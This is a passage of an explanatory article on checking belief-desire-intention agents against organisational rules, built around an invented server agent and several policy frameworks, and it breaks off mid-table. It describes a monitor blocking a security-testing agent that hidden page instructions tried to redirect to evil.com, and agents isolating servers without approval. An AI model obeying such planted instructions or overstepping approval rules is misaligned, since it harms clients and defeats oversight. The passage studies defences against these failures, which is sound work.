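# Keeping the intentions of belief-desire-intention agents consistent with organisational rules of engagement

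## Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, and the rules they work under

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by reasoning over three kinds of record: statements it currently treats as true (beliefs), states it would like to bring about (desires), and goals it has committed to, each with a plan for reaching it (intentions). Engineers have built such agents since the 1980s for jobs like managing telecommunications networks, diagnosing faults on the space shuttle and sequencing aircraft arriving at Sydney airport.

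An organisation that uses an agent normally sets limits on it, such as which systems it may access, whose consent it needs and how quickly it must react. These limits are called rules of engagement, or "rules" for short. BDI agents seem well suited to such rules because their commitments are stored as data before they act, so a person or a checking program can read them. But the beliefs behind a commitment may be wrong, approvals expire, and a plan that obeyed every rule at noon may break one five minutes later. The question is how far an organisation can keep an agent's commitments within its rules despite these problems.

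### From a theory of planning to a kind of software

The belief-desire-intention model began in philosophy. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that planning was missing from a common view of the early 1980s, which treated an intention as only a suitable desire joined to a belief about how to satisfy it. People decide in advance what to do, sometimes choosing between options they find equally attractive, and the plan then guides their later conduct in a way their desires alone did not.

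In Bratman's example, someone can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. Intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent with each other because people form them largely to coordinate what they do.

Bratman (1987) developed this into a full theory, in which intentions are elements of partial plans. Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older desire-belief view against the three facts Bratman had pressed: that intentions control conduct, that they have inertia, and that they feed into further reasoning. Engineers don't need to settle this dispute, since a program can store its commitments separately from its beliefs and desires whether or not human minds do.

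Committing to a plan mainly saves a program time. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in the meantime. A person who has decided to attend a meeting stops weighing up the whole afternoon; she works out how to get there and ignores options that would make her miss it. Their design does the same for a machine with a "compatibility filter", which discards options that clash with existing plans before any serious deliberation starts. They acknowledged that a fast filter might be "leaky", letting some incompatible options through, or "clogged", blocking some good ones. A second mechanism lets certain urgent options override the filter.

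Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, supplied a logic and then a practical software design. In the logic, which Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, set out, each way the world might be is a tree of possible futures that branches wherever the agent has a choice. The agent believes a statement φ, written BEL(φ), if φ is true in every tree it considers possible. GOAL(φ) and INTEND(φ) work the same way over two further sets of trees. The sets have to nest:

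- for every belief tree *b* there is a goal tree *g* that is a part of *b*;
- for every goal tree *g* there is an intention tree *i* that is a part of *g*.

Each goal tree is a belief tree pruned to the futures the agent wants, and each intention tree is pruned further to the futures the agent has committed to attempting. An agent cannot adopt a goal it believes is out of reach. Its goals must also be consistent with one another, though its desires need not be.

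The software came with a more practical argument. Decision theory, as Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, observed, would have an agent choose afresh whenever anything changes, which takes too long. An ordinary program runs to the end whatever happens, which is dangerous. Storing the current choice as an intention allows something in between. In their air-traffic system, OASIS, the agent that sequenced arrivals kept to a landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or stopped believing that the next one could make its slot. A shift in the wind was not enough to reopen the matter if every aircraft could still arrive on time. (When an agent should reopen a commitment is a design choice with several competing answers.)

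Rao and Georgeff noted that beliefs, desires and intentions don't need their own data structures. They used separate structures because this helps when a system must communicate with people, and because they expected it to simplify maintenance and verification. Anyone checking an agent against rules wants the same benefits.

### One turn of the reasoning cycle

An invented example is an agent that looks after a company's servers. Every 30 seconds it receives status messages about them, known as telemetry. At 14:00 the telemetry shows a database server, db-4, sending customer records to an unfamiliar outside address.

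The agent now runs a loop whose steps have stayed largely constant throughout the history of BDI research, according to *BDI Agent Architectures* (de Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan). The new message, a "percept", joins a queue of events, and the agent then revises its beliefs. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) describes this step as a function that takes in the percepts and the existing beliefs and guards against contradictions between them, so the agent replaces "db-4 is healthy" with "db-4 is leaking". The agent then uses its revised beliefs to generate the goal of stopping the leak.

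Next, the agent searches its plan library, the set of plans that its programmers wrote, for plans that serve this goal. Each plan has a context condition, a test on the agent's beliefs that must succeed before the agent may choose that plan. The agent picks one plan whose condition succeeds and stores it as an intention. It then executes a single step of one of its intentions, and the loop starts again.

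The cycle in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) has much the same structure. The agent first drops any goals it has already achieved, and it passes each change in belief that comes from outside to all its current intentions, whose plans may contain their own reactions to the change.

Because the agent carries out a plan one step at a time, fresh telemetry can arrive between any two steps. The basic loop tests the context condition when the agent chooses the plan but does not repeat the test before each later step, so the agent can still be carrying out a plan that it would no longer choose.

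The loop also has no step in which the agent consults a rule, so an organisation that wants its agent to obey rules has to add a mechanism for this. De Silva and colleagues left out architectures that add obligations to the three attitudes because they considered these outside Bratman's original concept.

### A plan and its tree

One of the illustrative agent's plans might look like this, with S standing for any server:

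```
WHEN the goal is:  stop_leak(S)
IF believed:       leaking(S) and reachable(S)
THEN do in order:  save_logs(S); isolate(S); achieve confirm_stopped(S)
```

The first line is the trigger, the second is the context condition and the third is the body. Isolating a server means cutting it off from the network. The last item in the body is a sub-goal, so the agent will have to find another plan for it when it gets there. Yadav and Sardina (2012), in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, shorten the same pattern to φ[α]ψ, which means that α is a reasonable plan for achieving ψ when the agent believes φ.

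A library usually holds several plans for one goal, and a goal-plan tree shows them together. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, uses an agent that wants coffee. It can go to the kitchen if a staff card is available, to a colleague's office if Ann is in, or to a shop if it has money. The goal of getting coffee is an OR node, where the agent picks one branch whose condition holds. The kitchen plan beneath it is an AND node, where the agent must do everything: get the card, walk to the kitchen, get the coffee. The server agent's tree, again as an illustration, has two branches:

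```
goal: stop_leak(S)                       choose one plan
 |
 +-- plan A, block     [if leaking(S) and destination_known(S)]
 |      1. action:  block_destination(S)
 |      2. goal:    confirm_stopped(S)
 |
 +-- plan B, isolate   [if leaking(S) and reachable(S)]
        1. action:  save_logs(S)
        2. action:  isolate(S)
        3. goal:    confirm_stopped(S)
```

Suppose the agent picks plan A, which does little harm, and the firewall rejects the change. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) describes how an agent usually recovers from a failed action. It backtracks to the event that started the plan and selects another plan, in this case plan B. Within a few turns of the loop, and without any human decision, an agent that set out to block one address is about to take a customer database offline. The company's rules determine whether it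 may do so.

### What "rules of engagement" means

"Rules of engagement" is a military term for the rules a government or commander issues on when, where and against whom units may use force, and how much. For instance, a patrol might have standing permission to return fire but need a senior officer's consent before calling in an air strike.

Computer security borrowed the term "rules of engagement" for penetration tests, which are simulated attacks that an organisation commissions against its own systems. Before the test, the client and the testers agree in writing which systems may be tested, when testing may take place, which techniques are forbidden (often including taking a live service offline) and whom to call if something breaks. The agreement also authorises acts that could otherwise be crimes.

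In company operations, the phrase "rules of engagement" has a looser meaning. It can cover change-approval policies, on-call procedures and limits on who may take a live system down. Many companies have all of these without using the phrase.

In each setting, someone with authority sets the rules and someone else later acts under them, often in a hurry and with incomplete information. The rules leave most of the method to the actor. They specify what the actor must do (an obligation), must not do (a prohibition) or may do (a permission). These depend on circumstances such as place, time or a person's consent, so the same act can be allowed at 14:05 and forbidden at 14:20.

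The illustrative server agent works under two rules:

- **R1.** The agent must not isolate a production server unless the duty manager has approved this within the last 10 minutes. (A production server is one that real customers depend on.)
- **R2.** The agent must stop a leak of customer data within 15 minutes of detecting it.

The rules are clear enough to a human reader, but a program would need them in a stricter form. They also interact in a slightly awkward way. If detection is at 14:00, R2 sets a deadline of 14:15. If the duty manager approves isolation at 14:03, the approval lapses at 14:13, two minutes before the deadline; only an approval given at 14:05 or later lasts until then. If the manager never answers and blocking the address keeps failing, the agent cannot satisfy both rules.

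### Three kinds of consistency

Bratman's 1984 paper names two demands on a set of intentions. Intentions are *weakly consistent* if they could all belong to one internally consistent overall plan, which roughly means a plan that could be carried out in full. An agent that intends to keep db-4 online until 15:00 and also to isolate it at 14:10 fails this test. Intentions are *strongly consistent* if the overall plan could also be carried out if the agent's beliefs were true. An agent that intends to isolate db-4 through a particular network switch, but believes that the switch is dead, fails this second test.

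BDI research has long worked on keeping an agent's intentions consistent with its beliefs and with each other. Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE*, gives these as the two reasons for agents to revise their intentions. Working software is less strict than the theory, however. De Silva and colleagues note that in languages where a goal describes a state to reach, an agent's goals need not be achievable together, and that adopted goals behave more like the desires of BDI logic. A designer therefore cannot assume that the programming language will keep commitments compatible.

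Consistency between intentions and rules is a separate demand. Bratman's reason for the first two is pragmatic, because inconsistent plans fail to coordinate anything. An organisation's rule binds the agent because the organisation has authority over it, and a plan that breaks the rule can still be a good plan. If the illustrative agent isolates db-4 at 14:01 without asking anyone, it breaks R1, even though its intentions fit together, its beliefs are accurate and the leak stops.

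But an agent must rely on its beliefs to check its intentions against rules. Whether R1 permits an action depends on whether db-4 is a production server, whether the manager approved, and when, and the agent has only its own records of these facts. In many BDI languages the belief store holds only positive statements, and de Silva and colleagues explain that the agent then implicitly believes anything absent to be false. If somebody forgot to enter db-4 in the inventory of production servers, the agent believes that it is not one, concludes that R1 does not apply, and isolates it with no violation on record.

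Side effects raise a subtler problem. Rao and Georgeff's 1991 logic lets an agent intend to have a tooth filled, believe that pain always comes with a filling, and still not intend the pain. This is a sensible account of intention, but rules usually apply to what someone does, whether or not they intend it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) discusses a man who is paid to pump water into a house and continues after realising that the water is poisoned. He does not intend to harm the people inside, but he still poisons them intentionally. Similarly, a server agent that shuts down a shared switch to stop one leak may cut off three production servers without intending to. To catch this, a checker has to examine what the agent believes will follow from the plan as well as the plan's goal.

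The timing of the check also matters because plans can be partial. Bratman and colleagues observed that a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is compatible with a plan to buy a book until one decides to pay for the book in cash. Similarly, the intention to stop the leak breaks no rule by itself, but it conflicts with R1 once the agent adopts plan B to carry it out.

Other intentions can also turn a compliant plan into a breach. Suppose the duty manager approves the isolation of db-4 at 14:03, and the agent also intends to copy the server's disks for investigators, which takes 11 minutes. Neither intention breaks a rule when checked alone. But if the agent starts the copy at 14:03 and isolates the server as soon as the copy finishes, the isolation happens at 14:14, which is within R2's deadline but one minute after the approval has lapsed.

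## Writing the rules so that an agent can check them

A duty manager who reads R1 knows roughly what counts as an approval and which servers are production servers, but the server agent can identify neither until someone links each phrase of the rule to a belief the agent can look up or an action it can take. This is most of the work of making a rule checkable, and it often raises questions that the policy's writers never settled.

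### Five fields for a rule

One widely used format comes from political science. In 1995 Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, set out a syntax for the rules, norms and shared strategies that structure how people act together. Researchers call it ADICO, after its five parts: attributes (who), deontic (must, must not or may), aim (what), conditions (when and where) and "or else" (what follows a breach). The two rules of the illustrative server agent fill it in like this:

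| Part | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | the server agent | the server agent |
| Deontic | must not | must |
| Aim | isolate a server | stop a leak of customer data |
| Conditions | it is a production server, and the duty manager has not approved its isolation in the last 10 minutes | within 15 minutes of detecting the leak |
| Or else | (empty) | (empty) |

The last row is empty because the company never decided what should happen after a breach. Without that part, Crawford and Ostrom would call R1 and R2 "norms", since they keep the word "rule" for statements with all five parts, though few engineers make this distinction.

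*Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) adds a slot for the object, the thing the action is done to. This slot exposes a gap in R1, which leaves unclear whether a manager's approval to isolate db-4 also allows the agent to isolate db-5. The wording "its isolation" in the table implies that it does not, but someone at the company should confirm this.

The codebook also separates statements that regulate conduct from "constitutive" statements, which define the terms that the others use. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) draws the same line and gives the usual symbols for the regulating kind: O for obligation, P for permission and F for prohibition. R1 can't work without definitions. Does a thumbs-up in the team chat count as approval? Do the 10 minutes run from when the manager sends the approval or from when the agent receives it? Once the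 company has answered, an engineer can write the two rules in a stricter form (still an illustration):

```
R1:  F( isolate(S) )       if production(S), and there is no approval(S, T)
                           with now - T <= 10 minutes
R2:  O( not leaking(S) )   by D + 15 minutes, if detected_leak(S, D)
```

S is a server, T is the time of an approval, and D is the time of detection. The agent can now look up each term among its beliefs, find it among its actions, or read it off a clock.

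### Actions, states and deadlines

R1 forbids an action, while R2 requires a state of affairs and leaves the method open. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* describes the logician Stig Kanger's notation for requirements like R2, in which Shall Do(x, q) means that the agent x has a duty to bring about the state q. The notation also makes clear where a "not" belongs. A "not" before "Shall" leaves the agent free to isolate the server or not, but one before "Do" forbids the agent to isolate it.

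To check an action rule, a program compares the agent's next action with the rule and looks up a few beliefs. State rules are harder to check because the program has to predict what the action will bring about, and because the state can change while the agent does nothing. *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) sets out 30 rules for simulated drones and ground robots guarding a military checkpoint with four gates. One state rule, WF-03, requires at least one of these units at each gate at all times. In the paper's simplified example of the system's input, the four units stand at the west, north and south gates and at the central checkpoint. This leaves the east gate empty, so the rule is already broken before the system has decided anything.

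WF-03 is a standing rule, which a program can test at any moment. An idle agent doesn't break a deadline rule such as R2 during the first 15 minutes, but once a program can observe the breach, it's too late to prevent it. The agent therefore has to work backwards from the deadline.

R1 also involves a different kind of timing, because one event has to come before another. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) expresses such rules with a "before" qualifier, as in a customer paying before the waiter serves the food. On its own, "before" would let the agent rely on an approval of any age, so R1 also needs an expiry. Temporal logics, which runtime monitors often use, can state both the order and the expiry exactly.

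The "or else" part of R1 is still empty. Frantz and Siddiki allow this part to hold another full statement, with its own actor, duty and conditions. The company might complete R1 with "or else the agent must report the isolation to the duty manager within 5 minutes". An agent that isolates db-4 without approval at 14:14 would then have to report it by 14:19. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after someone has failed in another duty. Such a duty can be useful even to a company that expects its software to make breaches impossible, because R1 and R2 can leave the agent with no way to obey both.

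### A penetration-testing letter as a contract

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) translates a complete set of rules of engagement from English into mathematics. In its invented example, a security firm sends an autonomous agent to test a client's web systems. Under the engagement letter, the agent may test all subdomains of example.com, but only with HTTP GET and HEAD requests, which normally read from a site without changing it. The agent may not touch local files or start local programs. It may make at most 10,000 requests and may send its reports only to the operator's dashboard.

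The letter would probably satisfy a human tester, but "all subdomains" is too ambiguous for a program to check. A subdomain can be an alias for another company's machine or point to a private address. A page can also redirect the agent to a different domain. Before the test begins, David and colleagues compile the phrase into a set of permitted addresses and ports. The compiler follows aliases according to a fixed policy, rejects private addresses unless the operator has listed them, and keeps the result fixed for a stated interval.

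"HTTP GET" is also less clear than it looks, because fetching one page involves an address lookup, a connection and an encryption handshake. The whole fetch counts as one event. The budget is based on the number of requests the monitor has let through, even if the agent's planner has a different total.

The resulting contract is a tuple, C = ⟨S, E_allow, E_forbid, B, D, Res, cost, flows⟩. S is the scope, the two E terms list allowed and forbidden effects, B gives the budgets for the resources in Res, and D states which kinds of data may go where. The functions "cost" and "flows" read off what an event uses up and what data it declares that it sends. A monitor sits between the agent and the outside world and admits an event *e*, given the earlier admitted events e₁ … eₙ, only if all of these hold:

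1. the target of *e* is in S;
2. *e* matches E_allow;
3. *e* does not match E_forbid;
4. for every resource *r*, cost_r(*e*) + cost_r(e₁) + … + cost_r(eₙ) ≤ B(*r*);
5. D permits every data flow that *e* declares.

In their worked trace, the agent requests an admin page on api.example.com, which is in scope, and the reply redirects it to admin.example-corp.com. The monitor allows the request but stops the agent from following the redirect. It blocks an attack on an in-scope login page because the attack uses a POST request. It also blocks a request to evil.com, which the agent attempts because a page it was testing contained hidden instructions to send its findings there.

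The central theorem is that for any finite sequence of attempted events, the events the monitor lets through satisfy the contract. This holds because an empty history satisfies every contract, and each further attempt either leaves the history unchanged or adds an event that has just passed all five tests. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified the core results.

The theorem assumes nothing about the agent, which may be confused, hijacked or hostile, but it requires every relevant effect to reach the monitor, correctly described, before it happens. Meeting this requirement takes some engineering. For example, a monitor deep in the operating system can detect a connection, but encryption hides whether it carries a GET or a POST. David and colleagues also show why screening tools in advance can't replace the monitor. If the agent can acquire tools written in a general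 programming language, no procedure can decide for every tool whether it will ever attempt a forbidden effect.

The proof also doesn't protect against a badly written contract, and the worked contract seems to be an example. Its disclosure clause lets vulnerability reports go to the dashboard, but every event has to pass all five tests, and the contract allows only GET and HEAD requests to example.com addresses. An ordinary upload is a POST request, so unless reports travel by a route the monitor doesn't cover, the agent can't report the vulnerabilities it finds.

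R1 would fit this framework if it were extended with time windows, which the core version lacks. R2 fits much less well, because the monitor can only allow or block actions and cannot make an agent act in time. An agent that does nothing satisfies every alignment contract, but the server agent would break R2 by doing nothing.

### When the rules conflict

An agent can always obey a set of pure prohibitions on its actions by standing still. Real trouble starts when the set also contains a "must". R1 and R2 do not contradict each other on paper, and whether the agent can keep both depends on events:

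| | Manager approves in time | Manager does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the address works | agent keeps both rules | agent keeps both rules |
| Blocking keeps failing | agent isolates db-4 and keeps both rules | agent has to break R1 or R2 |

The company can prepare for the bottom-right case in several ways, and each makes the agent behave differently. Suppose the agent detects the leak at 14:00, fails to block the address, and pages the duty manager at 14:02 but gets no reply.

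| What the company adds | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Priority: R1 outranks R2 | leaves db-4 online, keeps trying to block the address, and breaks R2 at 14:15 |
| Priority: R2 outranks R1 | isolates db-4 before 14:15 without approval |
| Exception: R1 lapses if a leak has lasted 12 minutes and the manager has not replied | isolates db-4 at 14:12 |
| Waiver: the head of security suspends R2 for db-4 until 16:00 | leaves db-4 online |
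| Escalation: if the manager is silent for 5 minutes, ask the head of security | pages the head of security at 14:07 and follows the answer |

Priorities are the easiest to write, but they leave much unspecified. If R2 outranks R1 only when the agent can't keep both, R1 should hold until the last moment when isolation would still meet the deadline. The agent therefore needs to know how long isolation takes. The company must also decide whether an agent that follows the higher rule has still broken the lower one, because that determines whether any "or else" duty applies.

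Coarse priorities lead to ties between rules. Solanki and colleagues label each of their 30 rules critical, high or medium, and 14 of them are "high". Among these are WF-03, which requires a unit at every gate at all times, and WF-06, which forbids redeploying all units "unless a confirmed threat requires it". When a confirmed threat does require it, WF-06 allows all units to be redeployed, but WF-03 still requires one at every gate. The labels can't resolve this conflict because both rules have the same priority, and Solanki and colleagues describe no procedure for breaking ties.

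One of their ten test commands, "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", comes close to this problem. Their strict score in effect applies "at all times" literally, so an uncovered gate counts as a failure, but their more lenient score can allow one if the system still meets the overall monitoring objective.

An exception is more exact than a priority because it specifies when a rule stops applying. Meyer and Inclezan (2021), in *APIA*, include exceptions in a design for BDI agents that plan under an organisation's policies. A policy author can mark a rule as "normally" true, which makes it a default that strict rules override. If two defaults clash, the author can state which one to prefer. If the author forgets, the agent may pick either, which is risky when the decision is whether to take a customer database offline.

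Someone has to foresee a case to write an exception for it. Waivers can cover unforeseen cases because a person with authority suspends a rule on the spot. (Some policy languages call the waiver of an obligation a "dispensation".) *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) gives waivers a fixed form. A policy card is a structured file that accompanies a deployed agent and lists its rules. The card's "exceptions" are waivers in the sense used here, and each has a named approver, a justification and a set period after which it expires. In a medical example, an override for remote clinics lasts 12 hours and requires the reference numbers of a two-person approval and a callback. A waiver doesn't help much at 14:10, however, if nobody with the authority to grant it answers the phone.

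Escalation has the same weakness in a milder form. An action rule in a policy card can allow an action, deny it or require escalation. In the banking example, a payment with a risk score of 0.70 or more has to wait for a supervisor. That delay is usually acceptable for a payment but not for a leak, and if the head of security is also asleep, the server agent has the same problem as before. An escalation rule therefore needs a time limit and a default for when nobody responds, and that default will itself be a priority or an exception. The banking card sets a target of handling 95% of escalations within the agreed time, so a bank that exactly met it would still need a default for the other 5%.

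### Finding conflicts before deployment

An organisation would rather discover that R1 and R2 can clash while it is writing them than at 14:14 on a bad afternoon. APIA offers one way to do this. It states policies as logic programs and hands them to a solver, which searches for a consistent set of conclusions. Meyer and Inclezan add two axioms: no action may be both obligatory and not permitted, and no action may be permitted when there is a duty to refrain from it. In slightly simplified notation, the illustrative rules become:

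```
obl(isolate(S))             if leaking(S), last_chance(S)
not_permitted(isolate(S))   if production(S), not approved(S)
```

APIA attaches obligations to actions rather than to outcomes, so the engineer has to translate R2 first. Here "last_chance" means that blocking has failed and only isolation, started now, can meet the deadline. Each of the four conditions is either true or false, which gives 16 situations to try. The solver finds a consistent answer in 15 of them. It finds none when an unapproved production server is leaking and "last_chance" is true, which shows the engineer where the rules conflict.

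If the engineer instead marks both rules as defaults, the solver returns two answers for that situation, one for each rule that could take precedence. The number of situations doubles with every condition added, but the larger difficulty is that the engineer has to think of the relevant conditions. The method works here only because the engineer thought of "last_chance", which appears nowhere in R1 or R2.

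Simple overlaps are easier to find, but rule writers still miss them. Mavračić prints three payment rules from the banking card, one each for allowing, escalating and denying. The rule for denying covers any payment flagged as going to a mule account (an account that criminals use to move stolen money). The rule for allowing tests the customer's identity check, the risk score, the device, the sanctions list, the amount and whether the payee is new, but not the mule flag. A small, low-risk payment to a known payee with a flagged account therefore matches both rules. The three rules also fail to cover an otherwise unremarkable payment of 2,500 to a known payee, which is over the limit for automatic approval but meets no condition for escalation or denial.

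Policy cards come with a validator, which checks that required fields exist, that a card doesn't expire before it takes effect and that the evidence fields agree across sections. None of the checks that Mavračić lists would catch the overlap. A solver could catch it by searching for a payment that satisfies the conditions of two rules with different effects.

Conflicts also arise when departments write their own rules. David and colleagues merge two alignment contracts by keeping only the targets, effects and disclosures that both allow, forbidding anything that either forbids, and taking the smaller of each budget. Any history that satisfies the merged contract satisfies both originals, as long as the two measure costs and data flows in the same way. But if a client's contract allowed only GET requests and a department's allowed only POST requests, the merged contract would be consistent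 but allow no requests, so the agent could do no work under it.

### More than permit and deny

So far each action has been either allowed or forbidden, but most of what an agent could do appears in no rule. For example, R1 and R2 don't mention blocking an outside address, even though this is the agent's preferred way to stop a leak.

Meyer and Inclezan handle this with three grades of compliance with the permission rules. A set of actions is strongly compliant if every action in it is known to be permitted, non-compliant if at least one is known not to be permitted, and weakly compliant otherwise. The organisation chooses how the agent treats these grades. In "paranoid" mode the agent acts only with explicit permission, so the server agent could not block the address until someone wrote a rule permitting it. In "subordinate" mode it may do whatever no rule forbids. "Cautious" mode prefers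 explicit permission but accepts the absence of a prohibition, and "best effort" mode accepts even a forbidden action if nothing else reaches the goal.

Obligations have their own modes. One lets the agent neglect a "must" as a last resort but never break a "must not", and another does the reverse. If the company wrote R1 as a "must not", the choice of mode would decide its conflict with R2. It would also decide every similar conflict in the rulebook, and most managers would not want a single setting to decide them all.

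APIA treats all past actions as compliant, so that an agent that once had no lawful option can still comply later. This is sensible for planning, but it means an "or else" duty can't depend on the agent's compliance status, and the designer has to store the breach as an ordinary fact.

Policy cards are better at specifying record-keeping and review. A card can list the evidence an agent must log with each decision, name events that trigger an immediate review, and require the agent to record a customer's consent. But a card doesn't model the effects of actions, so unlike APIA, it can't help an agent find another way to reach its goal.

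Neither proposal comes with much evidence of how it performs. Meyer and Inclezan work through four small cases in which an agent tries to greet a colleague who may be busy, and report no running times or failure rates. Mavračić shows that the example cards pass the validator, but nobody has measured an agent against the cards' target percentages.

### Approvals as objects

R1 depends on an approval that one party gives and another uses before it expires. ISO/IEC 15414, an international standard for describing how organisations and their computer systems work together, provides a way to represent such an approval. It treats obligations, permissions and prohibitions as objects, called deontic tokens, which the participants hold. An obligation token is a "burden", a permission token a "permit" and a prohibition token an "embargo". Actions such as requests, orders and promises create tokens or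 move them from one holder to another.

In the server example, the manager's approval at 14:03 creates a permit to isolate db-4, valid until 14:13. Detecting the leak has already created a burden, due at 14:15. Checking R1 now means checking whether the agent holds a valid permit. If the agent delegates the isolation to a separate network agent, it must transfer the permit along with the burden, or the network agent will have a duty that it is not allowed to carry out.

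The industrial software company XMPro wrote the article *Part 5* with Zoran Milosevic, co-author of a book on the wider family of standards. The article likens the tokens to the access tokens that let one website use an account on another. Deontic tokens are broader, since they can constrain any action, not only access to data. They also make it possible to trace a duty back to the person or organisation legally responsible for it, which matters because a program can carry a burden but can't be sued. XMPro says its own agents check the relevant tokens before every action and gives an oil refinery as an example, but it reports no test results. Withdrawing a token takes more care than issuing one. If the manager changes her mind at 14:08, the permit has to be cancelled wherever it has gone, including at a network agent that may be about to use it.

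## Checking a plan against the rules before committing to it

The natural time to check a plan against the rules is when the agent picks it and stores it as an intention. Until then the plan is only an option, and the agent can drop it without consequence. Within a minute of committing to it, the agent may have changed a firewall or copied a disk. Since about 2001, researchers have designed agents that check a plan when they select it, but they disagree about what an agent should do when its preferred plan breaks a rule.

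### Obligations as a fourth attitude

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, added obligations to the usual beliefs, intentions and desires, which gives the acronym BOID. Each attitude is a set of if-then rules. For the server agent, R1 would become the obligation rule "if db-4 is a production server and has no valid approval, do not isolate it". The designer gives every if-then rule its own number, and lower numbers take precedence.

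The agent starts with a set of observations W, which nothing can override, and builds a larger set of statements E from it:

1. At the start, E = W.
2. A rule "if *a* then *w*" is applicable when *a* is in E and "not *w*" is not in E.
3. The agent takes the lowest-numbered applicable rule that adds something new, and puts *w* into E along with everything that follows from it logically.
4. When no rule adds anything, the agent passes E to a planner, which works out the actions.

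Step 2 resolves conflicts in favour of the rule that applies first, because once *w* is in E, no later rule can add "not *w*".

An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be ranked in 24 ways. Broersen and colleagues keep the six rankings that put beliefs first, since an agent whose desires overrode its beliefs would be engaging in wishful thinking. They treat each ranking as a type of agent. An agent that ranks obligations above desires is "social", and one that ranks its prior intentions above both is "simple-minded" or "stable". In *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, Dastani and van der Torre (2002) likewise hold that how an agent resolves conflicts between these attitudes determines its type.

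The order matters for R1. Suppose the duty manager approves the isolation of db-4 at 14:03 and the agent commits to it, but by 14:14 the agent hasn't acted and the approval has lapsed. An agent with the order BIOD applies its prior intention first and puts "isolate db-4" into E, which prevents R1 from applying. This agent counts as social, yet it breaks the rule. An agent with the order BOID or BODI applies R1 first and drops the intention. Broersen and colleagues justify the stable order by arguing that commitments exist to give an agent's conduct some stability. In their example, someone who intends to go to the cinema but ought to visit his mother goes to the cinema unless he reconsiders. Most companies would want their server agent to put the obligation first.

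After each new commitment, the agent runs its belief rules again, so that E also collects the effects it expects. This is supposed to show what a plan leads to before the agent adopts it, but the simplest version can miss the side effects that R1 is about. Suppose R1 has already put "db-5 is not isolated" into E, and the desire to stop the leak then adds "shut down the shared switch". The belief rule "if the switch is down, db-5 is isolated" can't apply, because its conclusion contradicts something in E. The agent will then shut down the switch while assuming that db-5 stays connected. An engineer can prevent this by listing the link between switch and server among the observations, but has to know that this is necessary.

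A fuller version of BOID builds several complete sets and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues borrow an example to show why this helps. Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris, and can't do both. He must also tell Bob if he doesn't intend to do Bob's task. Skipping the task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob may damage Al's reputation. The duty to tell Bob arises only once Al decides not to do his task, so an agent that compared only the two tasks would miss it. The same would happen with R1 if the company added a duty to report any unapproved isolation. The agent should weigh that duty when deciding whether to isolate without approval.

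BOID is not widely used. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, attribute this to a lack of robust implementations, the extra computation needed when the rules use a richer logic, and the difficulty of foreseeing how a large set of rules will interact. Work on the design continues, though, and in *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) present a later version that makes explicit how an agent adopts goals, ranks them and forms intentions.

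### Changing the plans on offer

Another approach changes what the agent can choose from. Kollingbaum and Norman's NoA (Normative Architecture) is an early system whose agents always try to obey norms. In *Reasoning About Norms under Uncertainty in Dynamic Environments*, Criado, Argente and colleagues call such agents "norm-oriented" because they observe norms even when this stops them from reaching their own goals. They class BOID agents as "goal-oriented", which seems a poor fit for the social types. NoA's norms switch on and off with circumstances, as R1 does when an approval arrives, but the designer has to supply them in advance. According to Meneguzzi and colleagues, NoA came with small examples from a toy blocks world and no reported tests.

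Meneguzzi and Luck's (2009) agent receives norms as percepts while it runs, and either ignores or accepts each one. When an accepted prohibition comes into force, the agent scans its plan library and suppresses the plans that would break it. When an obligation comes into force, the agent gains a new goal and a plan for meeting it. The agent then chooses from the edited library in the usual way. The changes last until the norm expires.

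For the server agent, R2 would add the goal of stopping the leak, and R1 would suppress plan B (isolating the server) until the manager approved. However, Meneguzzi and colleagues explain that a norm in this system can refer either to a very specific instance of a plan or to all its instances. The company would therefore have to write one prohibition for every production server or stop the agent from isolating any server, including test machines that R1 doesn't protect.

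The agent also can't accept R1 and then decide that a breach is worthwhile in a particular emergency. *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, by Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, treats this as a gap, but a company that wants R1 to hold without exceptions might consider it the design's best feature.

### Simulating a plan and counting the breaches

Meneguzzi and colleagues' ν-BDI design (ν stands for norms) keeps the plan library unchanged and ranks the plans in it. Each norm has an activation condition, an expiry condition and limits on the values it covers, so one prohibition can apply to a range of servers or places. Each action has a list of the beliefs it adds and removes. Before committing to a plan, the agent simulates it on a copy of its beliefs, activating and expiring norms as it goes, and counts how many norms the plan would fulfil and how many it would violate.

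Their worked example is a flood. Zone 1 is at high risk, and the agent has a plan with three steps: close zone 1, evacuate its people to another zone, and send in emergency crews from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe zone. Another requires the crews to come from zone 2, 3 or 4. The agent can fill in the plan in six ways:

| People go to | Crews come from | Ban on unsafe zones | Duty to use nearby crews | Score |
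|---|---|---|---|---|
| zone 2 | zone 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| zone 2 | zone 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
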